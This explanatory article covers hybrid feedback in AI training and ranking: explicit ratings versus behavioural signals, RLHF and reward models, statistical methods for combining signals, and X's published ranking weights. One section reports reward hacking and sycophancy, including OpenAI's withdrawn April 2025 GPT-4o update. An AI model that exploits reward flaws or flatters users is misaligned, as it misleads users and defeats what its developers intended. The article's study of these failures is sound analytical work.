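# Hybrid Feedback: Combining Explicit Ratings with Behavioural Data in AI Training

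## Two kinds of feedback and how systems learn from them

Hybrid feedback combines two kinds of human signal to train an AI system or to rank what it shows. One is the explicit rating, a judgement a person gives on purpose. The other is the behavioural signal, something a person does for other reasons that engineers interpret as a sign of value. Designers of recommender systems, the programs that choose what appears in a video or news feed, have worked with both for years, and *Recommendation systems* (2011), a survey of the field, already uses the term "hybrid feedback". Developers of chatbots and coding assistants can now choose from the same two kinds of signal.

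Explicit ratings and behavioural data can disagree. A viewer might watch a video to the end, which counts in its favour, and then say in a survey that it was not worth the time. Developers who train a system on both signals must decide how to combine them into one objective and how much weight to give each when they conflict. Even then, the system may learn to raise both numbers without benefiting the viewer.

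Cases like this are common enough that researchers have studied them. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) treats regret as a comparison people make afterwards between what they got from a session and what they could have got instead. Earlier research that it reviews found that users rarely regret messaging or posting but often regret scrolling a feed or following recommendations, and that most regretted sessions began with a real purpose but lost it partway. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) makes the general point that people can choose things they don't want, so their choices do not always reveal their preferences. That paper sides with the long-run self and treats the impulsive self as an obstacle. Any designer who trusts the survey over the watch time makes a version of this choice, which is as much philosophical as technical.

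### Ratings, behaviour and the buttons in between

Explicit ratings include scores, comparisons and survey answers. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars. ChatGPT has sometimes shown users two answers to the same question and asked which is better. A programmer who scores a coding assistant's suggestion for correctness also gives an explicit rating.

Behavioural signals, which most papers call implicit feedback, come from ordinary use. In a video feed, they include clicks, watch time and skips. A chatbot user may copy an answer into a document; Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his online textbook on training from human feedback, adds asking for a new version, closing the tab and writing an angry message. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for feedback in users' follow-up messages. Chang, Gomez and colleagues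 (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded mouse movements and used webcams to track where people looked on the page. For a coding assistant, the obvious signal is whether the programmer accepts a suggestion. In the code editor Cursor, programmers do this by pressing Tab once.

Researchers disagree on whether button reactions (a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a heart) are explicit or implicit feedback. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) counts likes and thumbs as explicit. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, group liking with clicking as implicit feedback. The best reason to class a thumbs-down as an explicit rating is that people press it to pass judgement. But it resembles behavioural data in that users volunteer it while doing something else, and sometimes for someone else's benefit. Stray, Halevy and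 colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, prefer to describe a continuous spectrum from explicit to implicit. They give the example of Facebook's "Care" emoji, which sends a message to a friend and a signal to the platform at once.

Implicit feedback can also be deliberate. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 active users of platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and found that some clicked on posts, or hurried past ones they disliked, because they expected the algorithm to respond. The researchers call this intentional implicit feedback. In a log, such a click looks the same as one from somebody who only wanted to read the post.

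### What each kind measures, and at what price

Behavioural data is more plentiful than ratings. It accumulates in logs whether or not anyone intends to train on it, while most people never give a rating. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Cursor's suggestion model runs on every action a user takes and handles over 400 million requests a day. Ratings can also be expensive to buy. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, puts a fairly small contract with a data-labelling company at about $500,000, with the data arriving in weekly batches over roughly six weeks, and expects teams to throw out much of the early material. Asking users for ratings is cheaper but interrupts them.

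The two kinds of feedback also come from different people. Professional labellers produce most of the comparison data for the best-known chatbots, so their working conditions and written instructions shape what counts as a good answer. When users do the rating, Li and colleagues note a bias towards the more expressive users. Behavioural data covers a broader group, everyone who uses the product, though people who have given up on the product no longer appear in it.

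Ratings and behavioural data are both noisy, but behavioural data is noisier. *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) describes an experiment in which Amatriain and colleagues asked people to rate the same films on three occasions to measure how consistent each person's ratings were. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* adds that preferences drift during labelling and depend on how the question is framed. Clicks are less reliable because the number an item gets depends on its position on the page and the wording of its caption. A reader may also click on an appealing headline and then dislike the article. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (2020) cites a finding by Lu and colleagues that more than half of the clicks in a news recommender did not reflect what readers liked.

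Behavioural data is also ambiguous in a way that collecting more of it will not fix. A thumbs-down is clearly negative, but the absence of a click or a copy could mean many things. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in chatbots. Users often copy a good answer to a factual question to keep it, but they rarely copy anything from an open-ended conversation, even one they enjoyed. A system that treated every uncopied answer as a failure would learn to rate good conversational answers as bad.

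A rating records what someone thinks when asked, while a behavioural signal records what they did, from which their values must be inferred. According to the 2011 survey *Recommendation systems*, a high count of plays or purchases makes it more certain that a person likes something but doesn't show how much.

YouTube's engineers relied on clicks until they noticed, in 2011, that a viewer looking for footage of a Wimbledon match might click on several videos of fans talking about the match before finding it. They added watch time in 2012. Because people regret some of the time they spend watching, the engineers later began to count as "valued" only the time spent on videos that viewers rate at four or five stars in surveys. Few viewers answer these surveys, so the company trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

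Ratings and behaviour can still agree on average. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) compared survey answers from viewers on the Chinese video platform Kuaishou with the same viewers' behaviour. Viewers who answered "Satisfied" about a video showed more positive behaviour on it than their own average, and those who answered "Dissatisfied" showed less. Because these are averages, many individual viewers may still have finished videos they wished they had skipped.

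### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard way to train chatbots on feedback is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which the RLHF Book, Lambert's textbook, describes in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions by showing it good examples. They then collect human judgements and use them to build a reward model, a second model that scores any answer. Finally, they adjust the first model, now called the policy, so that its answers score well. The recipe OpenAI published in 2022 for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, used roughly 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the final step.

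The judgements usually take the form of comparisons. A labeller sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. To turn many such choices into scores, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a judge prefers the first of two answers as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

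where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of one point gives the better answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing.

Training runs the formula backwards. The choices are known and the scores are not, so the developers adjust the reward model until the choices that people actually made look probable. For each pair with a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, they minimise

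$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

A reward model that scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one incurs a loss of about 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer two points below, the loss is about 2.13, and the correction is correspondingly larger. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer need not be good. Both answers may be wrong, and the labeller may have picked the less bad one.

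Developers can use behavioural data at this stage by training the reward model on copies or clicks instead of labellers' choices. They can also compute rewards directly from behaviour, without a reward model. Jackson and colleagues give a simplified version of their method at Cursor, in which a suggestion should appear only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They assign a reward of 0.75 to an accepted suggestion, −0.25 to a rejected one and 0 to showing nothing. With an acceptance probability of $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p)$, or $p - 0.25$, which is positive exactly when $p$ exceeds 25%. The policy learns when to show nothing without labellers having to compare outputs. In recommender systems, as Stray and colleagues describe them, a model typically predicts how a user will respond to each item (watching, liking, replying,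 buying), and a formula combines the predictions into one ranking score.

In RLHF, the last step needs a brake. A policy that chases the reward model's score alone can wander far from the sensible language model it started as, so developers subtract a penalty for distance:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

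Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two differ in the probabilities they assign to possible answers. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Li and colleagues at Kuaishou, who apply the same objective to video ranking, state that the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

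Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability, and the reward model gives one a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. With $\beta = 4$, the trained policy gives the higher-scoring answer 56% of the time. This rises to 73% with $\beta = 1$ and 98% with $\beta = 0.25$. The penalty limits how far the policy moves toward the higher-scoring answer, whether or not that answer is right.

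Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges this solution to express the reward in terms of the policy's own probabilities, and substitutes this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss. Developers can train the policy directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, without building a reward model first.

### When the score and the goal come apart

A reward model's score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what its designers want. Watch time, star ratings and acceptance rates are also proxies. A proxy can be useful for a long time and then stop being useful, and optimising it past that point is usually called over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An over-optimised model gets better at earning the score, even on new examples, but the score doesn't quite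 match what the designers want.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without the expense of collecting many human judgements. They used a fixed "gold" reward model to stand in for human judges, trained a second, proxy reward model on its labels, and tracked the gold score as they optimised against the proxy. Optimising too far against the proxy can lower the gold score, and the relationship between the two followed a regular curve whose shape depended on the optimisation method. The experiment isolates the statistical problem, but it leaves out human judges' errors because a gold model is more consistent than people are.

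Reward hacking is a more specific fault, in which the system scores well by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing what its designers intended. Lambert's examples range from policies that repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores, to long and confident answers that score well and help nobody. Sycophancy, telling users what pleases them even when it is inaccurate or against their interests, is harder to catch because the flaw lies partly in the people giving the feedback, who tend to like agreement. In April 2025 it reached the public in an update to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which the company withdrew three days after release, according to Lambert in *Lecture 9*. Sycophancy matters especially for hybrid feedback because a flattering answer may well earn a thumbs-up and also bring the user back the next day, in which case the behavioural data would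 repeat the error in the explicit rating.

To find out whether a change has helped, companies generally run an A/B test, a live experiment that randomly assigns users or traffic to two or more versions of a system and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, a difference in results can be attributed to the change rather than to differences between the groups. Somebody still has to choose the outcome that decides the test. It might be a survey score or retention, meaning whether users come back after a set time, but either is again a proxy for whether the change helped. When YouTube first added watch time to its recommendations, views immediately fell by 20%, so the change would have failed a test that counted only views.

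## Theory: estimating one value from ratings and behaviour

One way to combine ratings, clicks and return visits is to treat each as an imperfect measurement of how much an output was worth to the person who received it. Developers cannot observe that value directly, so they have to estimate it from these measurements before they choose the weights in a training objective. Each method below relies on at least one assumption that developers cannot check from the data alone, such as that ratings are right on average or that nobody hides a post they value.

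### Treating every signal as a choice

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, start from the idea that people reveal what they want whenever they pick one option over another, even if they are not trying to communicate. Their examples come from robotics. A person who switches a robot off could have left it running, so the robot can infer that the person preferred stopping to whatever it was about to do. To interpret a choice this way, a developer must specify which options the person had and what each would have meant for the system's behaviour.

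Let $c_i$ be the choice a person makes when giving signal $i$, $\mathcal{C}_i$ the set of options, $\psi_i(c)$ the outcome that option $c$ stands for, and $r$ the reward, meaning how good an outcome is for the person. The probability of seeing $n$ signals together is

$$P(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid r) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{e^{\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c_i))}}{\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_i} e^{\beta_i\, r(\psi_i(c))}}.$$

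$\beta_i$ describes how reliably people pick the better option when they give signal $i$. (It is unrelated to the $\beta$ that sets the strength of the KL penalty in RLHF.) When $\beta_i$ is zero, people choose at random, and when it is large, they almost always choose the best option. With two options and $\beta_i = 1$, each factor is the Bradley-Terry formula. Bayes' rule converts the product of the factors into a probability for each candidate reward.

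Suppose a developer knows that one of two answers is better by one point, but has no idea which. A user prefers answer A in a direct comparison, where $\beta = 2$, but copies answer B, where $\beta = 0.5$. The comparison multiplies the odds on A by $e^2$, about 7.4, and the copy divides them by $e^{0.5}$, about 1.6. That leaves an 82% chance that A is better. The chance would be 50% if four users in total copied B, and 38% if five did.

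If the developer had assigned copying the same reliability as the comparison, a single copy would have cancelled out the comparison. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this kind of mistake in simulations and a user study, and found that overestimating people's reliability can make the learned reward much worse. It recommends estimating $\beta$ from real data for each type of feedback instead of using one default. Estimating it helped even when people's errors were systematic and did not fit the formula.

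Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the signals are independent once the reward is known. If five users copy B because of its neat formatting, they have all made the same mistake, but their choices are counted as five independent pieces of evidence.

Errors can also come from misjudging which options the user had. The developer can see both answers in a comparison, but has to guess from a log what else the user might have done. Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong reward estimate. The problem is worst when the user does nothing. Their framework treats leaving the robot running as a choice, so it counts as mild approval. But a chatbot user who doesn't press thumbs-down may be satisfied, busy, or unaware that the button exists.

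Suppose people press thumbs-down on 5% of the answers they dislike and never on answers they like. If half of all answers are good, an answer with no thumbs-down has a 51% chance of being good. A developer who assumed that people press the button on 90% of bad answers would put that chance at 91%. The data are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumption about how often people leave bad answers unrated.

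Even a thumbs-down can be hard to interpret. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a learner according to how well it did relative to their expectations. A thumbs-down would then mean that the answer was worse than the user expected, so a usually excellent chatbot could receive a thumbs-down for an answer that would have pleased a weaker chatbot's user. They also propose learning from a person's choice of which type of feedback to give. If someone switches a robot off instead of correcting it, that suggests a correction would not have been enough. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot user who closes the tab instead of asking for another version.

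### Weighting by precision

When each signal is already a numerical estimate of value, there is a simpler method. Let $X_r$ be the estimate from ratings and $X_b$ the estimate from behaviour, with independent errors whose variances are $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. If both are right on average, then so is any weighted average $wX_r + (1-w)X_b$, and the only question is which weight gives the smallest variance. *Statistical Foundations for a Google Play User-Review Sentiment Index* (2026) derives the answer by setting the derivative of the variance to zero:

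$$w = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1/\sigma_r^2}{1/\sigma_r^2 + 1/\sigma_b^2}.$$

Each signal gets a weight proportional to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. This favours behaviour, because platforms have so much behavioural data that random errors nearly average out. If the ratings have a variance of 0.04 and the behavioural estimate 0.0001, behaviour is 400 times as precise and receives 99.75% of the weight.

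Suppose the behavioural estimate may also be biased, perhaps because people click on things they don't value. The developer doesn't know the size or direction of the bias but expects it to be around 0.3 either way, so they give it a standard deviation of 0.3 and a variance of 0.09. This raises the expected squared error of the behavioural estimate from 0.0001 to 0.0901. The formula then gives ratings $0.0901/(0.04+0.0901)$, or about 69% of the weight.

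| Estimate | Weight on ratings | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings alone | 100% | 0.20 |
| Both signals, ignoring the bias | 0.25% | 0.30 |
| Both signals, counting the bias | 69% | 0.17 |
| As above, with 100 behavioural signals that share one bias | 69% | 0.17 |
| As above, with 10 behavioural signals that have separate biases | 18% | 0.09 |
| One behavioural signal and twice as many ratings | 82% | 0.13 |

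A developer who ignores the bias gets a worse estimate than the ratings alone would give. The formula would also give a typical error of only 0.01, when the real one is 0.30. *Adaptive Combination of Randomized and Observational Data* (2021) describes the same fault in medical statistics, where researchers combine small randomised trials with large but possibly biased records of ordinary care. Precision weights reflect only how noisy each source is, so the combined estimate is also biased.

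Adding more behavioural signals does not reduce a bias they all share. If each of $n$ signals equals the true value plus a bias $b$ plus its own noise, their average is the true value plus $b$ plus a noise term that shrinks as $n$ grows. For example, a sensational headline might raise clicks, time on the page and shares together. A platform that recorded all three would then have little more information about value than one that recorded only clicks. Ten signals with unrelated biases would cut the error by about half, but it may be hard to find ten such signals in how people use an app.

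The developer also needs some idea of how large the bias is. If the ratings are right on average, the gap between them and the behavioural estimate is an unbiased estimate of the bias. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (2022) reviews several methods that use this gap. One sets the weights from the square of the gap. Another pools the two sources unless a test shows that the gap is larger than chance would explain, in which case it discards the behavioural data.

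A single gap is only a rough measure of the bias, because with the variances above, even an unbiased behavioural estimate would typically differ from the ratings by 0.2. According to *Data fusion for efficiency gain in ATE estimation* (2024), inserting the gap into the formula gives the doubtful source too little weight on average, which wastes useful data when the bias is small. Some methods accept this loss to limit the error when the bias is large. *Combining Observational and Experimental Datasets Using Shrinkage Estimators* (2020) describes one that does worse than precision weighting when the bias is tiny, but whose expected error stays bounded however large the bias becomes. In *Introducing the b-value*, Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026) suggest reporting how large the bias would have to be before the combined result stopped being statistically significant, so that readers can judge whether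 a bias of that size is plausible.

All of these methods assume that one source is correct on average. An error that both signals share, such as a bias toward flattery, cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, so a developer could mistake their agreement for accuracy.

### Anchoring value on one trusted signal

Precision weighting requires estimates on the same scale, but a retweet, a video view and twelve seconds spent looking at a post have no common scale. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, treat value as a hidden yes-or-no variable $V$, where $V=1$ means the user valued the item. They choose one strong piece of explicit feedback, the anchor $A$, and state in advance what it implies about value. They infer what all the other behaviours, $B$, imply about value from how those behaviours occur alongside the anchor. The system ranks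 items by $P(V=1 \mid A, B)$, the probability that the user valued an item given everything they did with it.

They applied the method at Twitter to notifications that an algorithm had chosen for each user, such as an alert that several accounts had liked a post. Users could press "See less often" on a notification, and this button served as the anchor. The researchers assumed that nobody presses it on something they value, so that $P(V=1 \mid A=1) = 0$. For any pattern of behaviour $b$, it follows that

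$$P(V=0 \mid B=b) = \frac{P(A=1 \mid B=b)}{P(A=1 \mid V=0, B=b)}.$$

The numerator is how often people press the button on notifications that received a given behaviour, which is in the logs. The denominator is how often they press it on notifications they do not value. Suppose, using invented figures, that the denominator is 2%. If people press the button on 0.8% of the notifications they open, then 40% of opened notifications had no value to them. If they press it on 0.1% of those they retweet, then 5% of retweeted notifications had no value. Rare button presses can therefore be used to estimate how well much more common behaviours indicate value.

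The method requires three things of the anchor. Whether a user presses it must depend on value, whatever else the user did. Pressing it must not cause any of the other recorded behaviours. Once a user has pressed it, earlier steps such as opening the notification must give no further information about value.

The researchers also had to estimate how often people open or click on notifications they value and how often they do so with ones they don't. They compared notifications that Twitter had sent at random with ones its algorithm had chosen, assuming that none of the random ones had value and that half of the chosen ones did. They call this a heuristic to use with care, since an algorithm trained to attract clicks will produce more clicks for reasons other than value.

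They fitted the model to three days of data, and small changes to its structure greatly changed the results. A version that treated all behaviours as independent once value was known produced mostly negative probabilities, which are impossible. A more realistic version did not account for people being more likely to press "See less often" after opening a notification, probably because they need to look at it before judging it. In the invented example, if the true rate after opening is 4% instead of 2%, then only 20% of opened notifications lacked value, half the model's estimate of 40%.

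The same distortion appeared in Twitter's data. Starting from a 50% chance that a notification had value, the version without this link lowered the chance to 32% after a click and 25% after the user watched a video. The full version raised it to 65% after a click, 77% after a video and 93% after a reply. It also captured a combination that would be difficult to write into a weighted sum by hand. A long stay in the app implied a 91% chance of value if the user had come in through the notification, but only 64% if they were already in the app when they clicked on it.

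If the anchor is wrong, all of these figures are wrong too. Milli and colleagues considered the "Favorite" button as a positive anchor but noted that people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation. "See less often" might fail too. If users in the invented example also pressed it on 0.4% of the notifications they valued, say because they had already seen the post, then 25% of opened notifications would lack value, but the method would still report 40%. Deliberate misuse could do more damage. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that people often use such controls strategically, for example by reporting or blocking posts to influence what others see. A system that used such a control as its anchor would learn to treat whatever behaviour accompanied the targeted posts as a sign of low value.

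Milli and colleagues judged their model mainly by whether its results looked sensible, such as a reply counting for more than a click. They argue that engagement figures cannot validate a measure designed to differ from engagement. That is reasonable, but it means the evidence for the model depends largely on what its designers expected. Asking users would be a stronger test, and researchers later surveyed Twitter users about individual tweets in their timelines.

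### Predicting the ratings people did not give

Another approach treats the survey answer as the measure of value, and engineers predict missing answers from people's behaviour and the features of each item. YouTube's model of survey responses works this way, and it is not unusual. Cunningham and colleagues summarise a workshop with participants from seven large platforms, five of which already used surveys about individual items.

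One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, with better results in some cases. This correlation is weak, since the predictions account for only 4% of the variation in the answers. If both follow a bell curve, the model would put two randomly chosen items in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the shortfall probably comes from noise in the answers, which would keep even a perfect model of people's opinions below a correlation of 1. A small improvement over chance can still be useful across billions of recommendations. But a predicted rating is a much poorer guide than a real one, and a designer who gave the two equal weight would repeat the mistake of overestimating $\beta$.

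The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Surveying a random sample of users, as platforms usually do, doesn't prevent this, though it avoids some of the bias in buttons and clicks, where a small group of very active users supplies most of the data. Suppose a platform asks 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 light users to rate a video. A hundred heavy users reply with an average of 4 stars, and 20 light users reply with an average of 3. The plain average is 3.83. To correct for the different reply rates, statisticians weight each answer by one divided by the probability of answering, so each heavy user who replied counts as 10 people and each light user as 50. The average falls to 3.5, which is right for two groups of equal size.

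A fuller correction combines these weights with the predictions. If $m(x_i)$ is the rating that the model predicts from person $i$'s behaviour, $e(x_i)$ the estimated probability that this person answers, $y_i$ the answer, and $R_i$ is 1 for people who answered and 0 for everyone else, the estimated average rating is

$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[m(x_i) + \frac{R_i}{e(x_i)}\big(y_i - m(x_i)\big)\right].$$

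The first term uses behaviour to predict a rating for everyone. The second uses the ratings people actually gave to measure how far off the predictions are and adjusts the average accordingly. With enough data, the result is correct if either the prediction model or the estimated response rates are correct, so statisticians call it doubly robust. The adjustment corrects the average but does not make the prediction for any one person more accurate.

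These corrections fail when the decision to answer depends on the opinion in a way that does not show in behaviour. If dissatisfied viewers dismiss the survey but watch just like everyone else, no reweighting of the recorded answers will recover their views. The platform would have to get answers from some of the people who normally ignore the survey. Participants at the workshop also reported that the same model could work better for some users or some subjects, such as cats or politics, than for others, so a platform may need extra survey answers where its predictions are weakest.

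### When people do not choose what they want

Estimating value from behaviour assumes that the two are connected in a way the developer can identify. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* describes a case where behaviour during a session cannot reveal value at all. In its model, the user has an impulsive self, which moves on to the next item whenever the last one was tempting, and a reflective self, which decides whether to leave only when the impulsive self is not in control. The model describes a session with four numbers. Each item is worth $\bar v$ on average to the reflective self while its interest lasts. After each item, that interest continues with probability $q$. The impulsive self takes over with probability $p$, which the paper calls the "moreishness" of the content. Each item also takes up time that the user could have spent on something else worth $W$.

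The reflective self wants $1/(1-q)$ items on average. After that, the user stays for another $p/(1-p)$ items out of impulse, losing $W$ on each. If the user visits at all, the expected session length $T$ and net value $S$ are

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}.$$

Swapping $p$ and $q$ leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. If $\bar v = 4$ and $W = 1$, a user with $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.5$ wants five items, views six on average and gains 14. With $q = 0.5$ and $p = 0.8$, the user still views six items on average, but wants only two and gains 2. A platform that records only session lengths can't tell these cases apart, however much data it collects.

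An A/B test that measured time spent would also be misleading here. If the platform starts from the better of these cases and steadily makes its content more moreish, the average session grows from six items to 20 while the user's net value falls from 14 to zero. Beyond that point the user stops visiting, and engagement drops from its peak to zero. The paper proves that whenever only moreishness changes, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net value.

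However, maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. The paper shows that when the most engaging content isn't the most valuable, it must either be more moreish than the most valuable content or hold the user's interest for longer while offering less value per item. A long series of instructional videos, where one short video would have done, is an example of the latter.

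A small number of explicit ratings can show which case applies. The platform could ask people how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. Satisfaction rises with session length in the example where users gain 14, but eventually falls in the example where they gain 2, because very long sessions are mostly impulsive. The platform could also ask how long people had meant to stay, or check whether fewer people were visiting while those who still came stayed longer. It can then judge how far to trust its behavioural data without needing enough ratings to rank every item. The paper leaves open how best to merge the two kinds of data into one objective.

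### Reading value from return visits

Returning to an app the next day is less likely to be an impulse than watching one more video. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, therefore propose inferring value from when people come back. The title uses the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thinking. They assume that each session makes another visit more likely in two ways: through a temptation that fades quickly and through a sense of having got something useful, which fades slowly. The rate at which a user visits at time $t$ is

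$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left[a_{t'}\,\delta_f\, e^{-\delta_f (t-t')} + u_{t'}\,\delta_s\, e^{-\delta_s (t-t')}\right],$$

where $\mu$ is the user's baseline rate and the sum runs over past visits at times $t'$. The numbers $a_{t'}$ and $u_{t'}$ measure the temptation and the usefulness of what the user saw on each visit, and the decay rate $\delta_f$ is larger than $\delta_s$. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process and use similar models for earthquakes, where each shock makes others more likely for a while.

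The researchers prove that enough data on visits will reveal both effects if three conditions hold. The decay rates must differ, the content must vary enough between sessions to show which items cause which effect, and what the platform shows must not depend on when the user visited before. A platform that saved its most tempting posts for people who had been away would violate the last condition.

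The tests used only simulated users who behaved exactly as the model assumes. With the decay rates $\delta_f$ set to 4 and $\delta_s$ set to 1, temptation fell to about 2% of its initial strength after one unit of time, and usefulness fell to 37%. Recommending items by their estimated usefulness achieved the highest value possible in the simulation. Recommending by a mixture of both effects, which stood in for ordinary engagement, achieved roughly half as much when temptation and usefulness conflicted even slightly. The estimates got worse as the two decay rates became closer, and when the rates were equal the method could not separate the effects. One of these tests used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. That is more than any real person produces, so a platform would have to pool data from people who behave alike.

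Agarwal and colleagues use return visits as evidence of value but warn against maximising them, because a platform could increase its daily users by making every session so tempting that people came back before the effect wore off. The method also assumes that whatever fades slowly is value, so it would count someone's habit of opening an app every morning as value. The researchers cite evidence that usefulness and long-term retention go together, but they leave long-term addiction out of the model and accept that people may keep returning to a platform that does not serve their goals.

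## How weights are set, and how they change with the stakes

Precision weighting gives more accurate signals more influence. The engineers who run social media feeds usually start with a cruder method, a weighted sum whose weights they choose and keep revising. Cunningham and colleagues describe a sum of predicted reactions as the core of a typical ranking algorithm, although a full system often has hundreds of other terms and adjustments. Developers who train chatbots on several rewards must also choose weights, and some have replaced part of the sum with fixed limits.

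### Weights chosen by hand

In spring 2023 Twitter, now X, became the first major platform to publish its formula. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains it in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*. For each post, models predict the probability that the viewer will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

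$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k\, P(\text{viewer takes action } k).$$

Posts with higher scores appear higher in the feed. Twitter kept the weights outside the code because its engineers changed them often. A reply counted as much as 27 reposts in the first published version, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, and a revision soon halved that figure. The table compares the revised 2023 weights, as listed by the software vendor PostEverywhere, with the August 2026 weights from Antipov (2026), *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*.

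| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Copying the link to share it | not listed | 20 |
| "Not interested" or "show less" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

The −74 weight also covered blocking and muting, which now have their own weights. X released more code in January and May 2026. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers said the January release was of little use to them. The May release gave the formula without the numbers, which the August release included. Outsiders still cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes, an objection several commenters raised under Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

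The weights in the August code multiply the probability that this viewer will act, not the number of people who already have. A report has 468 times the weight of a like, which led some readers to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a note the next day to correct them. According to the note, a report is on average less than a thousandth as likely as a like, so across all posts, predicted reports subtract less than half of what predicted likes add.

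Suppose a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.1% chance of pressing "not interested". With the August weights, the like and the reply each add 0.05 and "not interested" subtracts 0.043, for a score of about 0.057. If the chance of "not interested" rises to 0.3%, the score falls to about −0.03. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, reports that X squeezes negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, which ranks posts with negative scores below all the others but preserves the order among them.

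A weight in this formula therefore both compensates for how rare an action is and reflects how much the platform cares about it. The published numbers don't separate these two effects, so they can't be read as a scale of severity. X penalises a likely mute (−58.8) more than a likely block (−31.2), although blocking is the harsher act.

A single weight also means little without the others. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, reports that by December 2026 X had raised the penalty for "not interested" four times since August, to −55.72. But the weight on a like had also risen, to 0.708, so the penalty went from being equivalent to 86 likes to 79. The weight on a copied link stayed at 20, so the penalty rose from the equivalent of 2.2 copied links to 2.8.

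X's formula weights positive and negative explicit ratings very differently. The like has one of the smallest positive weights, while copying a link, which people do for their own reasons, has the largest in Antipov's list. The heaviest penalties are all for buttons people press to reject something. In 2023, Narayanan approved of the high weight on negative feedback because it lets people improve their feeds by objecting. He also approved of leaving out predictions of whether someone will pause over a post, since people pause over trash they would never share. The August 2026 weights do include a small credit of 0.004 for each predicted second of viewing.

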